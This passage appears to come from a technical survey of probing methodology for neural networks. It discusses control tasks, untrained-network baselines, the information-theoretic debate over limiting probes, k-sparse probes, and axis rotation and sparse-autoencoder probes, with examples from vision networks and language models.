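The subtraction is only a rough correction. A probe that finds one direction for "animal" does not need to memorise classes, so the 16 points do not measure how much of its real score came from memorising. A score close to 100% also leaves less room for a difference. A clearly positive gap in selectivity makes it unlikely that memorised classes explain the combination's whole advantage, but a gap near zero does not show that memorisation explains all of it.

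Selectivity depends heavily on the number of classes. With 100 classes instead of 1,000, the best single filter would get about 68% of the random labels right by luck, and the combination could fit all of them. If the scores on "animal" stayed the same, the selectivities would be 2 and −5 points, a gap of −7. This gap would be very weak evidence about animals, because the combination could fit any random labeling of so few classes. A control for a probe with 256 weights therefore needs many hundreds of classes. Broden's 584 object classes are enough for a usable but fairly easy control, on which the same formula gives the combination 81%.

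We must also select the filter again for the control task, because choosing among 256 filters is part of the single-filter probe's flexibility. If we kept the animal filter and fitted only its threshold to the random labels, its control score would be about 53% instead of 56%. The single filter's selectivity would then rise to 17 points, and the gap in selectivity would fall to 6.

#### Which concepts have a usable control

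Part-of-speech tags work well as a test case because each tag covers many words, but many visual concepts do not cover many classes in this way. "Dog" is a single object class in Broden, so a random labelling with equally few "yes" classes would replace "dog" with another class, such as "chair". A probe could score well on this control without memorising anything, because the network represents chairs. A control for "dog" would need a large enough set of finer classes, such as the breeds in ImageNet. Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures, too few for a control on 256 filters.

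For segmentation, a researcher could give the random label to every pixel of an object class and score the masks by IoU. Classes that usually cover many pixels would then count for more, so the classes randomly labeled "yes" should also cover about as much area as the real concept.

Testing a probe on classes absent from its training data also prevents it from raising its score by memorising a list. A control task adds nothing in this setting, because accuracy on it would again be at chance. However, a probe that has learned a general rule may still fail because the new classes look unusual.

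### Untrained networks as a second baseline

A control task trains the probe on the trained network's activations with replacement labels. Researchers can also train the probe on the original labels, using a network with the same architecture but random weights. This untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, so any score on it comes from the pixels, the way the architecture processes them, and the probe.

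Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two upper layers with a layer of the same kind that had random weights but read the same trained word vectors. These are the results of the linear probe on part-of-speech tagging:

| Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the random layer and less accurate than probes on the first, but they have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes on the random layer can easily identify the word and use it to guess the tag, while probes on the second layer have to rely more on something ELMo has learned about grammar. They also cite Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that trained networks clearly outperform untrained ones when the probe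 has less training data.

In vision, the researcher would repeat the comparison on an untrained AlexNet, again choosing the best filter and training the combination. Filters with random weights still respond to mixtures of colours and edges, and a weighted sum can extract more from 256 of them than from one. If the score gap were 0.15 in the untrained network and 0.20 in the trained one, most of the trained network's gap would probably have little to do with what it learned. Fong and Vedaldi's conv1 results make such a result seem quite possible.

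The two baselines deal with different explanations of the gap:

| Baseline | Kept | Replaced | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | trained network | labels | extra weights win by memorising which classes count as "yes" |
| Untrained network | labels | network weights | any filters of this architecture would give the same gap |

Neither baseline rules out that the probe assembled the concept itself. In the example with fur and muzzles, the combination does badly on an untrained network, which has no fur filter. It also does badly on the control task, because the random class labels are unrelated to fur and muzzles. It therefore passes both tests, even though the probe may have been the first to combine fur and muzzles. Similarly, a probe that detects cows partly by grass can pass both tests if the trained network has a good grass filter.

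#### The state of the evidence in vision

No published vision study appears to have run either control while comparing single filters with learned combinations. Fong and Vedaldi tested AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and five self-supervised AlexNets, but all of these networks were trained, and the paper does not appear to report a control task. An untrained network might have a higher ratio of combination score to single-filter score than the self-supervised networks, which would weaken the claim that the self-supervised networks encode concepts in a more distributed way.

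In the closest existing control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's conv5 layer, so that each new axis was a random weighted sum of filters, and looked for the new axis that best matched each concept. For most of the concepts they illustrate, the best original filter had a higher IoU than the best new axis. This is evidence that the filter axes match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of filters do. The control doesn't test learned combinations, whose weights depend on the concept's labels, so it can't show how much of Fong and Vedaldi's gap comes from the fitting.

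### Controls for a known shortcut

A control task that assigns a random label to each class tests for one shortcut, recognising the class and recalling its label. A researcher who suspects a different shortcut can design a control task to test for it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a recent example from language models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models answer questions by writing out their reasoning, and recorded the hidden state at each position in the text. They then inserted each state into a run in which the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it did not, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

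The suspected shortcut was position, because states from early in the text led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting how far along a state was. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes on every task:

- The **origin control** gives all states at the same position one random label, while keeping the overall success rate. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting the position.
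- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe can gain something by detecting the position, but the labels no longer show which questions the model got right.

These are the average AUCs over 25 tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
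| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Both controls scored above the chance level of 0.5, so the probes can read some information about position. The real labels were much easier to predict, and selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. However, the causal judgement task in Qwen had an AUC of only 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. That probe had hardly learned anything, so its positive selectivity alone would not be worth reporting.

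In vision, a control task could use the scene instead of the position. Suppose half the pictures show fields and half show other places, and 80% of the field pictures but only 20% of the others contain a cow. A researcher could shuffle the "cow" labels within each group. A probe that only recognises fields would be right 80% of the time on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. A probe that recognises cows and scores 95% on the real labels would have a selectivity of about 15 points if a version trained on the shuffled labels learned to recognise fields. Running this control on both the single filter and the combination would show how much of the score gap the scene alone could explain.

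*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control to the random labels. It studies probes meant to detect whether a language model saw a set of test questions during training. The questions the model has seen may differ superficially from the others, so the paper requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from those surface differences alone. For photographs, the equivalent would be a classifier that uses only simple properties such as average colour and sharpness.

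### The dispute over limiting probes

Control tasks encourage researchers to prefer probes that memorise badly. Not everyone agrees that probes should be limited in this way.

#### The argument for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They define probing as measuring the mutual information between the activations R and the labels T:

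I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The average loss of a probe on new data, in bits, is

loss = H(T | R) + misfit

where the misfit is the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The misfit is never negative, so every probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates the information. The best probe underestimates it least. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information in the activations.

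Pimentel and colleagues also argue that a network's activations cannot contain more information about the labels than its input does, because processing the input cannot create such information. A language model's activations therefore contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the activations contain exactly as much, because different sentences almost certainly produce different activations. An image network probably discards some details, so its activations contain at most as much information about dogs as the pixels do.

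The rule that processing cannot create information has an awkward consequence for the score gap. One filter's response is a function of the whole layer's activations, so the layer must contain at least as much information about "dog" as filter 176 does. With perfect probes, the gap could never be negative. Pimentel and colleagues compare activations R with a simplified version c(R), which they call a control function, and define the gain as

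G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

Discarding every filter except 176 is one possible c. The gain is then the information that the other 255 filters add to what filter 176 already provides. If we measure the score gap as a difference in loss, we get

measured gap = G + misfit of the single-filter probe − misfit of the combination.

Suppose the other filters add G = 0.30 bits, and the misfit is 0.05 bits for the single-filter probe and 0.12 bits for the combination. The measured gap is then 0.23 bits, and more data and better probes would bring it closer to 0.30. But a positive G can come from noisy copies of the same filter, from a filter that cancels noise, or from a grass filter. Using the best probe therefore measures G more accurately, but does not show that the encoding is distributed in any of the stricter senses.

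#### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues recognise that researchers may care less about how much information there is than about how easy it is to extract, but they say that nobody had yet properly defined ease of extraction. They compared BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But BERT's measured gain over fastText was negative in six of eleven languages, and lowest in Turkish (−4.2%). Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite dataset. So even with large, carefully tuned probes, the score depended on what the probe could learn as well as on the information available.

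Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "encode" means. Limiting the probe makes sense if the word means that the network holds the concept in a form its later layers can easily use, but not if it means only that the information is present. In the first case, a linear probe on all the filters is a reasonable limit, because it can extract roughly what a unit in the next layer could, while a probe with several hidden layers can extract things that the next layer cannot.

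This argument supports restricting probes to linear ones, but not to a single filter, because the next layer can read all 256 filters as easily as one. Comparing one filter with many therefore tests whether the network aligns a concept with its filter axes, and limiting the number of filters needs a different justification.

#### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel and colleagues also object that a control task is unlike natural language. Many words change part of speech depending on the sentence ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word one fixed tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, which needs no learned weights. They ask why a probe should be penalised for being able to memorise, since people also learn vocabulary by memorising.

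Visual categories are also probably learned partly by memorising. A chihuahua and a Great Dane look so different that anyone who calls both "dog" has probably memorised at least some of the category. Memorising is not a fault in general, but the comparison is meant to show how far a probe's score can be attributed to the network, and memorising by the probe makes that harder to judge. If the probe learned the list of breeds from the labels, a high score is weak evidence that the network groups the breeds together.

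Hewitt and Liang's complex probe mistook some singular names for plurals. They see these errors as a sign that less selective probes can be less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the complex probe made fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on the simpler probe will misinterpret the network more often. Pimentel and colleagues are more persuasive on this point, because one kind of error doesn't settle which probe is more faithful.

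#### Control tasks and control functions

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two positions. They point out that a probe can have a low loss either because the activations contain a lot of information or because the probe has a small misfit, and take this as support for Hewitt and Liang's distinction. The support is limited, because a small misfit can at best bring the loss on new data down to H(T | R), so it cannot compensate for information that the activations lack.

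Their main result is that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent if researchers measure both with the loss instead of accuracy. For a control task with random labels, they find

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − (misfit on the real task − misfit on the control task) + a constant.

The control function gives an expression of the same form. Both methods estimate the information accurately if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well, but nobody can calculate the misfits directly.

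The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, which is true when each image gets a fresh random label. The assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where the label depends on the word, because the word can usually be decoded from the activations. It also fails when random labels are assigned to object classes, because a trained vision network separates those classes well. The equivalence therefore holds for per-image random labels, which are a weak control, but probably not for the useful controls that assign labels by word or class.

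Zhu and Rudzicz also trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because the values are similar to the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same measure. Since those are also below 0.2, the experiment suggests that the choice of measure has a large effect on which probe looks best.

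#### Random labels also measure the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenge the assumption that a control task isolates the probe's contribution. If the random labels depended only on the probe's ability to memorise, the probe should score about as well on any network. They tested this with the language model GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. They gave each word a random part-of-speech tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, and obtained these accuracies in percent:

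| Probe | Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Linear | untrained | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| One with hidden layers | trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| One with hidden layers | untrained | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |

The probes memorised the random tags much better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This can make selectivity misleading, as it does for their third method, which trains a short prefix for the model's input instead of a separate probe. This method had the lowest selectivity on the trained network (19.80), which suggests that the prefix learns much of the task itself. But on the untrained network it got only 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58% it would get by always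 choosing the most common tag. By that baseline, it learns the least of the three methods.

The same problem would affect vision networks. A network that separates breeds more cleanly also makes it easier for a probe to learn random labels assigned to breeds, so its control score rises and its selectivity may fall. Comparing selectivity between layers, or between trained and self-supervised networks, is therefore risky. A layer could have low selectivity because it represents classes unusually well.

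The problem is smaller when the single filter and the combination read the same layer of the same network, as they do in the score gap. The control then measures how much each probe can memorise from these particular activations, which is what we want to know. Some of the problem remains, because a combination can use the differences between classes in all 256 filters, while a single filter can use only its own. Part of the combination's higher control score therefore comes from how well the layer separates the classes, and subtracting it may over-correct. Reporting all four scores (real and control, for the single filter and the combination) along with the selectivities lets readers see where a difference comes from.

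## Limiting how many filters a probe may use

A control task measures how much a trained probe can memorise. Researchers can also restrict the probe before training by allowing it non-zero weights on at most k filters, which makes it a k-sparse probe. In conv5, k = 1 gives the single-filter probe and k = 256 gives the full combination, so the score gap compares only the smallest and largest values of k. Training probes at several values of k shows where between them the score rises.

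The k-sparse probe solves this problem:

minimise L(w, b) subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k

Here L is the loss on the training images, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. Choosing the filters is the hard part. A layer of 256 filters has 32,640 pairs, about 175 million sets of four and about 410 trillion sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, and different methods can give different curves for the same activations.

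### Four ways to choose the filters

#### Keep the largest weights and refit

Agrawal et al. and Fong and Vedaldi both drew their subset curves by training a probe on all 256 filters, keeping the k filters with the largest absolute weights, and training a new probe on those alone. The first probe usually minimises L(w, b) + λ‖w‖², where the second term discourages large weights.

The size of a weight depends on the scale of the filter's responses. A filter whose responses run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 needs a weight only a hundredth as large for the same effect, so the researcher should rescale the responses first. A harder problem is that each weight in the first probe also depends on the other 255 filters, most of which the researcher then removes.

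*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a more gradual version called adaptive thresholding. It reduces the number of neurons in stages and refits the probe at each stage, so the remaining weights can adjust before the next cut.

#### Penalise the absolute size of the weights

The L1 penalty replaces the limit on the number of filters with a cost:

minimise L(w, b) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₅₆|)

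An L1 penalty adds λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero. If the move reduces the loss by less than that, the best weight is exactly zero. A squared penalty rarely produces exact zeros, because it adds almost nothing for weights near zero.

With a squared-error loss and uncorrelated filters, the L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, but never past zero. If that amount is 0.10, weights of 0.50 and 0.08 become 0.40 and 0. This removes the weak filter but also shrinks the good filter's weight, so researchers often refit the chosen filters without the penalty. They also have to try several values of λ to get a particular k.

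When several filters respond to nearly the same thing, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined the L1 penalty with a squared penalty (the elastic net) because neurons work in groups. The study found that some grammatical categories, such as verbs, are spread over many neurons, while interjections are spread over fewer. These counts depend partly on the mixture of penalties, since a larger squared penalty keeps more of the neurons that respond alike.

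#### Add one filter at a time

Greedy forward selection starts with no filters. At each step, it refits the probe with each remaining filter added in turn and keeps the filter that improves the probe most. Selecting eight filters out of 256 requires fitting 2,020 small probes.

Greedy selection never removes a filter once it is chosen, so it can miss filters that are useful only together. In the noise-cancelling example, filter A responds to dogs and grass and scores 75%, filter B responds only to grass and scores 50%, and A minus B scores 100%. If there is also a filter C that correctly indicates whether a dog is present 80% of the time, greedy selection by accuracy takes C first and then A, which gives 90%, although A and B are the best pair. The greedy curve reaches 100% only at three filters, but the true curve reaches it at two.

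#### Search all the sets

An exact search solves the original problem directly:

minimise, over all sets S of at most k filters, the lowest loss that a probe on S can reach

Trying every set is practical for pairs. For larger sets, Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which skips groups of sets that it proves cannot beat the best one found so far. They searched only the 50 neurons whose average responses differed most between the two classes, and they stopped each search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. The result is therefore guaranteed to be the best set only among those 50 neurons, and only if the search finished. A neuron that cancels noise can have the same average response in both classes, so it would probably not be among the 50.

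The guarantee also applies to the training loss, and a more thorough search is more likely to find sets that fit by luck. Four fixed filters can fit about 1% of the possible labellings of 20 images. But 256 filters contain 175 million sets of four, so at least one set will almost certainly fit any given labelling. Gurnee and colleagues describe sparse probes as having minimum capacity, which is true of the weights but not of the choice of neurons. Specifying the chosen set adds about 27 bits to the description length for four filters out of 256 and 49 bits for eight, which is a lot for 50 images but very little for 10,000.

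### Correlated filters and unstable choices

Suppose filters 1 and 2 both respond more strongly to pictures with dogs, by one standard deviation on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences in average response and ρ is the correlation, the best linear weights are proportional to

w₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²) and w₂ = (d₂ − ρd₁) / (1 − ρ²)

The researcher has to estimate d₁ and d₂ from a sample of images. Small errors in these estimates have large effects on the weights, even if the estimate of ρ is exact:

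| | d₁ | d₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sample A | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.51 | −0.49 |
| Sample B | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.49 | 1.51 |

With 20 pictures of dogs and 20 without, a difference of 0.10 between the two estimates is quite ordinary, since it is one standard deviation. A researcher who keeps the largest weight would choose filter 1 in sample A and filter 2 in sample B, and the other three methods would also tend to select whichever filter happened to have the higher estimate.

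The choice between the two filters hardly affects the score. A probe using either filter alone is right 69.1% of the time, and one using both with the true weights is right 69.4% of the time. A curve of score against k can therefore be reproducible even when the list of chosen filters is not. Repeating the selection on different samples of images would show which filters are consistently selected.

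Ranking filters by weight can put the least informative one first. Suppose a third filter responds to dogs by only 0.6 standard deviations, but its errors are independent of those of the other two. Its weight is 0.60, while filters 1 and 2 have weights of only 0.51 each because they are near-copies and split the weight between them. Yet filter 3 alone is right only 62% of the time, less often than either of the others.

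The three filters together score 72%, 3 points more than the best single filter. If the researcher instead chooses the single filter by largest weight, the measured gap is 10 points. Fong and Vedaldi chose their single filters for classification this way, as did Agrawal and colleagues. A filter that only cancels noise can also receive a large weight, and its score alone may be close to chance.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

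A curve of score against k depends on the ranking of the filters and on the probe trained on them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested the ranking and the probe separately. They tried to predict grammatical attributes such as tense and gender from M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT that represents each word with 768 numbers. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave 156 usable combinations.

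They compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking sorts neurons by their weights in a linear probe, a method they adapted from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018).
- The Gaussian ranking adds neurons greedily, using a probe that assumes each neuron's responses follow a bell-shaped distribution.
- The "probeless" ranking, their own, sorts neurons by how much their average response differs between labels, without training a probe.

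They then gave every ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe. As baselines, they added a random ranking and reversed versions of all three, which put the supposedly worst neurons first.

In almost half of the 156 combinations, the rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the rest, differences between the probes could outweigh differences between the rankings. The Gaussian probe sometimes scored higher with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In other cases the Gaussian probe did badly, occasionally scoring lower than always guessing the most common label would, and the linear probe scored higher with a poor ranking.

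The Gaussian probe was also less selective beyond a certain number of neurons, so Antverg and Belinkov attribute part of its success to memorising words. No single ranking was best for every set size. For small sets, even the linear probe scored higher with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but for larger sets the linear ranking was better.

This matters for the claim by Agrawal and colleagues that most object classes need 30 to 40 filters, because they used one SVM to rank the filters and another of the same type to produce the scores. Trying several rankings with the same probe would show how many of those filters the search added unnecessarily. Keeping the ranking fixed and changing the probe would show how much the count depends on the probe.

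### Sparse sets of activations for visual attributes

An early study of sparsity in vision used the L1 method on AlexNet. In 2015, Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, tried to predict 25 attributes, such as "furry", "striped" and "red", from 9,600 labelled images. They gave the probe every activation in the network, about 660,000 per image, and fitted the weights for each attribute j by solving

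minimise Σᵢ (wⱼ·xᵢ − lᵢⱼ)² subject to ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ

where xᵢ holds the activations for image i, lᵢⱼ is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and μ limits the total absolute size of the weights.

On the images used for fitting, the AUC levelled off close to 1 at μ = 200, where the probe used 1.2% of the activations. Escorcia and colleagues see this as evidence that the network encodes attributes sparsely. However, 1.2% of the 660,000 activations is about 7,900 weights, and there were only 9,600 images. By Cover's count, a linear probe with that many free weights could fit nearly any labelling of the images. The limit on the size of the weights may rule out some labellings, but telling how many would require a control with shuffled labels. Escorcia and colleagues also describe an AUC of 0.51 with only about 3,000 activations as still quite high, although guessing would give 0.5.

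Their results on held-out images are more informative. They used five-fold cross-validation, with separate images for choosing μ, and compared the sparse probe with dense linear SVMs on each of the network's last three layers. These are the AUCs in percent:

| Attributes | Sparse probe, all layers | SVM on fc6 | SVM on fc7 | SVM on fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (11) | 90.5 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
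| Texture (8) | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Pattern (2) | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Shape (4) | 88.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| All 25 | 89.0 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

The sparse probe does slightly better overall, so a small share of the activations is enough to predict these attributes well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the sparse probe could use all eight layers while each SVM used only one. The extra layers probably explain some of the advantage on colours, for which Escorcia and colleagues found the lower layers important.

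Each filter also produces many activations per image, 169 in conv5 and thousands in conv1. AlexNet's convolutional layers have only 1,376 filters, so 7,900 activations could include several from every filter. The finding that 1.2% of the activations suffice is therefore compatible with an encoding that involves most of the filters.

When Escorcia and colleagues switched off the chosen activations for all 25 attributes, AlexNet's accuracy at recognising objects fell further than when they switched off equally many random activations in the same layers. The difference was more than 20 points in some cases. However, although each attribute's set was fairly small, at μ = 100 the 25 sets together covered about a fifth of the network and more than 80% of the upper layers fc6 and fc7.

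### Sparse probes on language models

Gurnee and colleagues applied k-sparse probes on a much larger scale. They studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 features in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech and the occupations of named people. Their score was F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. These are average scores on held-out text, using the best layer for each feature and model:

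| How they chose the neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in average response | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

Of the three methods, ranking by probe weights is the worst for choosing one neuron and the best for choosing eight. With the same neurons and data, the score gain from one neuron to eight is 0.088 when ranking by probe weights and 0.058 when ranking by difference in average response, so the apparent gap is about 50% larger with probe weights. The exact search took 53 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for the difference in average response, and its advantage disappeared at eight neurons, presumably because of the time limit.

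The random neurons' score rises by 0.18 between one neuron and eight, twice as much as for any of the selected sets. We should therefore expect a rising curve even from neurons that nobody chose for the feature.

#### What the chosen neurons respond to

Some features seem to need only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in several models that were active almost only on French text or on Go code. Many neurons in the early layers distinguished compound words such as "social security" from other phrases that contain one of the same words, but those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three such neurons, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. They interpret this as superposition, because the unrelated phrases that activate each neuron mostly differ from neuron to neuron.

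In other cases, each neuron represented one part of a category. The concept "athlete" could have a neuron for each sport, and a probe for "athlete" would add up their activations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that researchers can recognise this case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. It is harder to recognise a composition such as "living female footballer", where three neurons for separate properties are all active together.

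The number of neurons needed also depended on the size of the model. Representations became sparser on average in larger models, but some features split into more specific ones. A small model might use one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A probe for "capital letters" then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents the text in more detail. The same could happen to "dog" if a larger vision network has more filters for particular breeds.

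### Reading a curve of score against k

#### A plateau from the first filter

If the score at k = 1 is as high as at any larger k, one filter is enough to predict the concept on these images. This is good evidence against the claim that a linear probe needs a combination. It doesn't show that other filters lack the concept, because a sparse probe can leave out copies of the filter it uses. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search to find redundant ones.

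A plateau also does not show that the filter responds only to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. The test had included too few headings to affect the score.

#### A slow rise

When a probe's score keeps improving over dozens of filters, no small set found by the search is as good as a large one. Researchers often take this as a sign of a distributed encoding, but the score would also rise slowly if the network had noisy copies of one dog filter or if the probe gathered weak evidence from the background.

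Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, and sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They doubt that this probe had found a representation of falsehood and think it more likely picked up signs of an unexpected word. For a vision concept, plotting accuracy against the number of filters for a control task as well would show how much of a slow rise comes from the probe's growing capacity.

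#### A rise followed by a fall

Adding filters can't lower the best possible score on the training images, so a score can fall only on held-out images or when training stops short of the best weights. A fall means that, with this amount of data, the extra weights hurt performance more than they helped. Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation scores for materials and parts fell in this way.

The peak is easily mistaken for the number of filters that encode the concept. Suppose four filters each respond to dogs by one standard deviation and the other 252 by only 0.1, with independent errors. We can estimate the accuracy of a simple probe that weights each filter by its measured difference in average response:

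| Training images with dogs (and as many without) | Best 4 filters | All 256 filters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 89% |

With 20 images of each kind, the probe's score peaks at a few filters and then falls as more are added, but with 1,000 it keeps rising and reaches a higher peak. In both cases the activations are the same, and all 256 filters carry information about "dog".

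### Rotating the filter axes

All of these curves count filters, so they depend on the axes along which the network's activations are written. To see how much, take a layer where one filter responds to dogs by two standard deviations and the other 255 contain only independent noise. One filter is enough, and it scores 84%. Now rotate the 256 axes at random, so that each new axis is a weighted sum of all the filters. The rotation loses no information, and the full linear probe can still reach 84%. These are the approximate best scores at each k:

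| Axes the probe may use | Original filters | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 58% |
| 4 | 84% | 63% |
| 16 | 84% | 71% |
| 64 | 84% | 80% |
| 256 | 84% | 84% |

The score gap grows from 0 to 26 points, and a plateau turns into a slow rise. A slow rise in a real network is therefore informative about the concept only if the filter axes have a special role.

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier work had found no difference. If that were right, rotating a layer would change which concepts its axes match, but not how many. Rotation should reduce that number if the network's own axes are special.

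Zhou and colleagues took the 256 conv5 filters of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, multiplied the activations by a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles), and ran Network Dissection on the new axes. They repeated this for partial rotations between the original and fully rotated axes, and each time counted how many different concepts matched at least one axis. The count fell as the rotation increased, and they report a significant drop in both networks they tested. Filters therefore match human concepts better than random directions do, and counting filters is meaningful in these networks.

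*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the test on newer networks. Rotation again reduced the match between units and concepts in an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It made no difference in a ResNet-50 modified to have no activation function at the tested layer, or in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network that also lacks one there. Even before rotation, these layers had far fewer units that matched concepts. In layers like these, the number of filters a probe needs depends largely on an arbitrary choice of axes.

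*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether small image classifiers depend on their particular axes by randomly rotating a layer's activations and then retraining. Retraining could not make up for the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the earlier layers had never learned anything. The study also compared networks trained from different random starting points. Their neurons matched less well than those of two untrained networks, except in the narrowest networks. Two training runs may therefore produce quite different neurons, and a concept that takes one filter in one network might take several in the other.

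### Sparse autoencoder features and dense probes

If filters are not the right units to count, researchers can try to learn better ones with a sparse autoencoder. Its units, often called latents, are meant to correspond to single concepts. If they do, a sparse probe on the latents should perform nearly as well as a dense probe on the original activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained an L1-penalised probe on them. The baselines used the original activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

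To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and compared the test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. These probes also did not help on average with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Larger k gave better scores, so even in axes designed for sparsity, the few best latents did not capture everything that a dense probe could use.

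The result doesn't show that the concepts are distributed in the network. The autoencoder may have lost some of the information or found the wrong directions. Many of the datasets, such as one on whether a headline made the front page, probably don't correspond to any single direction. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect set of directions might give a probe only a mild advantage.

One single latent reached an AUC of 0.989 for places in Italy, and another reached 0.99 for sentences containing "living room". When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the second latent's AUC fell to 0.64, because it responded mainly to the English phrase. The probe's performance had plateaued at k = 1 even though this latent detected something narrower than the concept of a living room.

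The measured advantage of autoencoder probes depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Earlier work had reported a small advantage for probes that pooled each latent over all the words in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that on 19.6% of datasets, such probes beat a baseline that read only the last word. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a sensible way to pool words too. A comparison between one filter and many can go wrong in the same way if the researcher puts more effort into one side.

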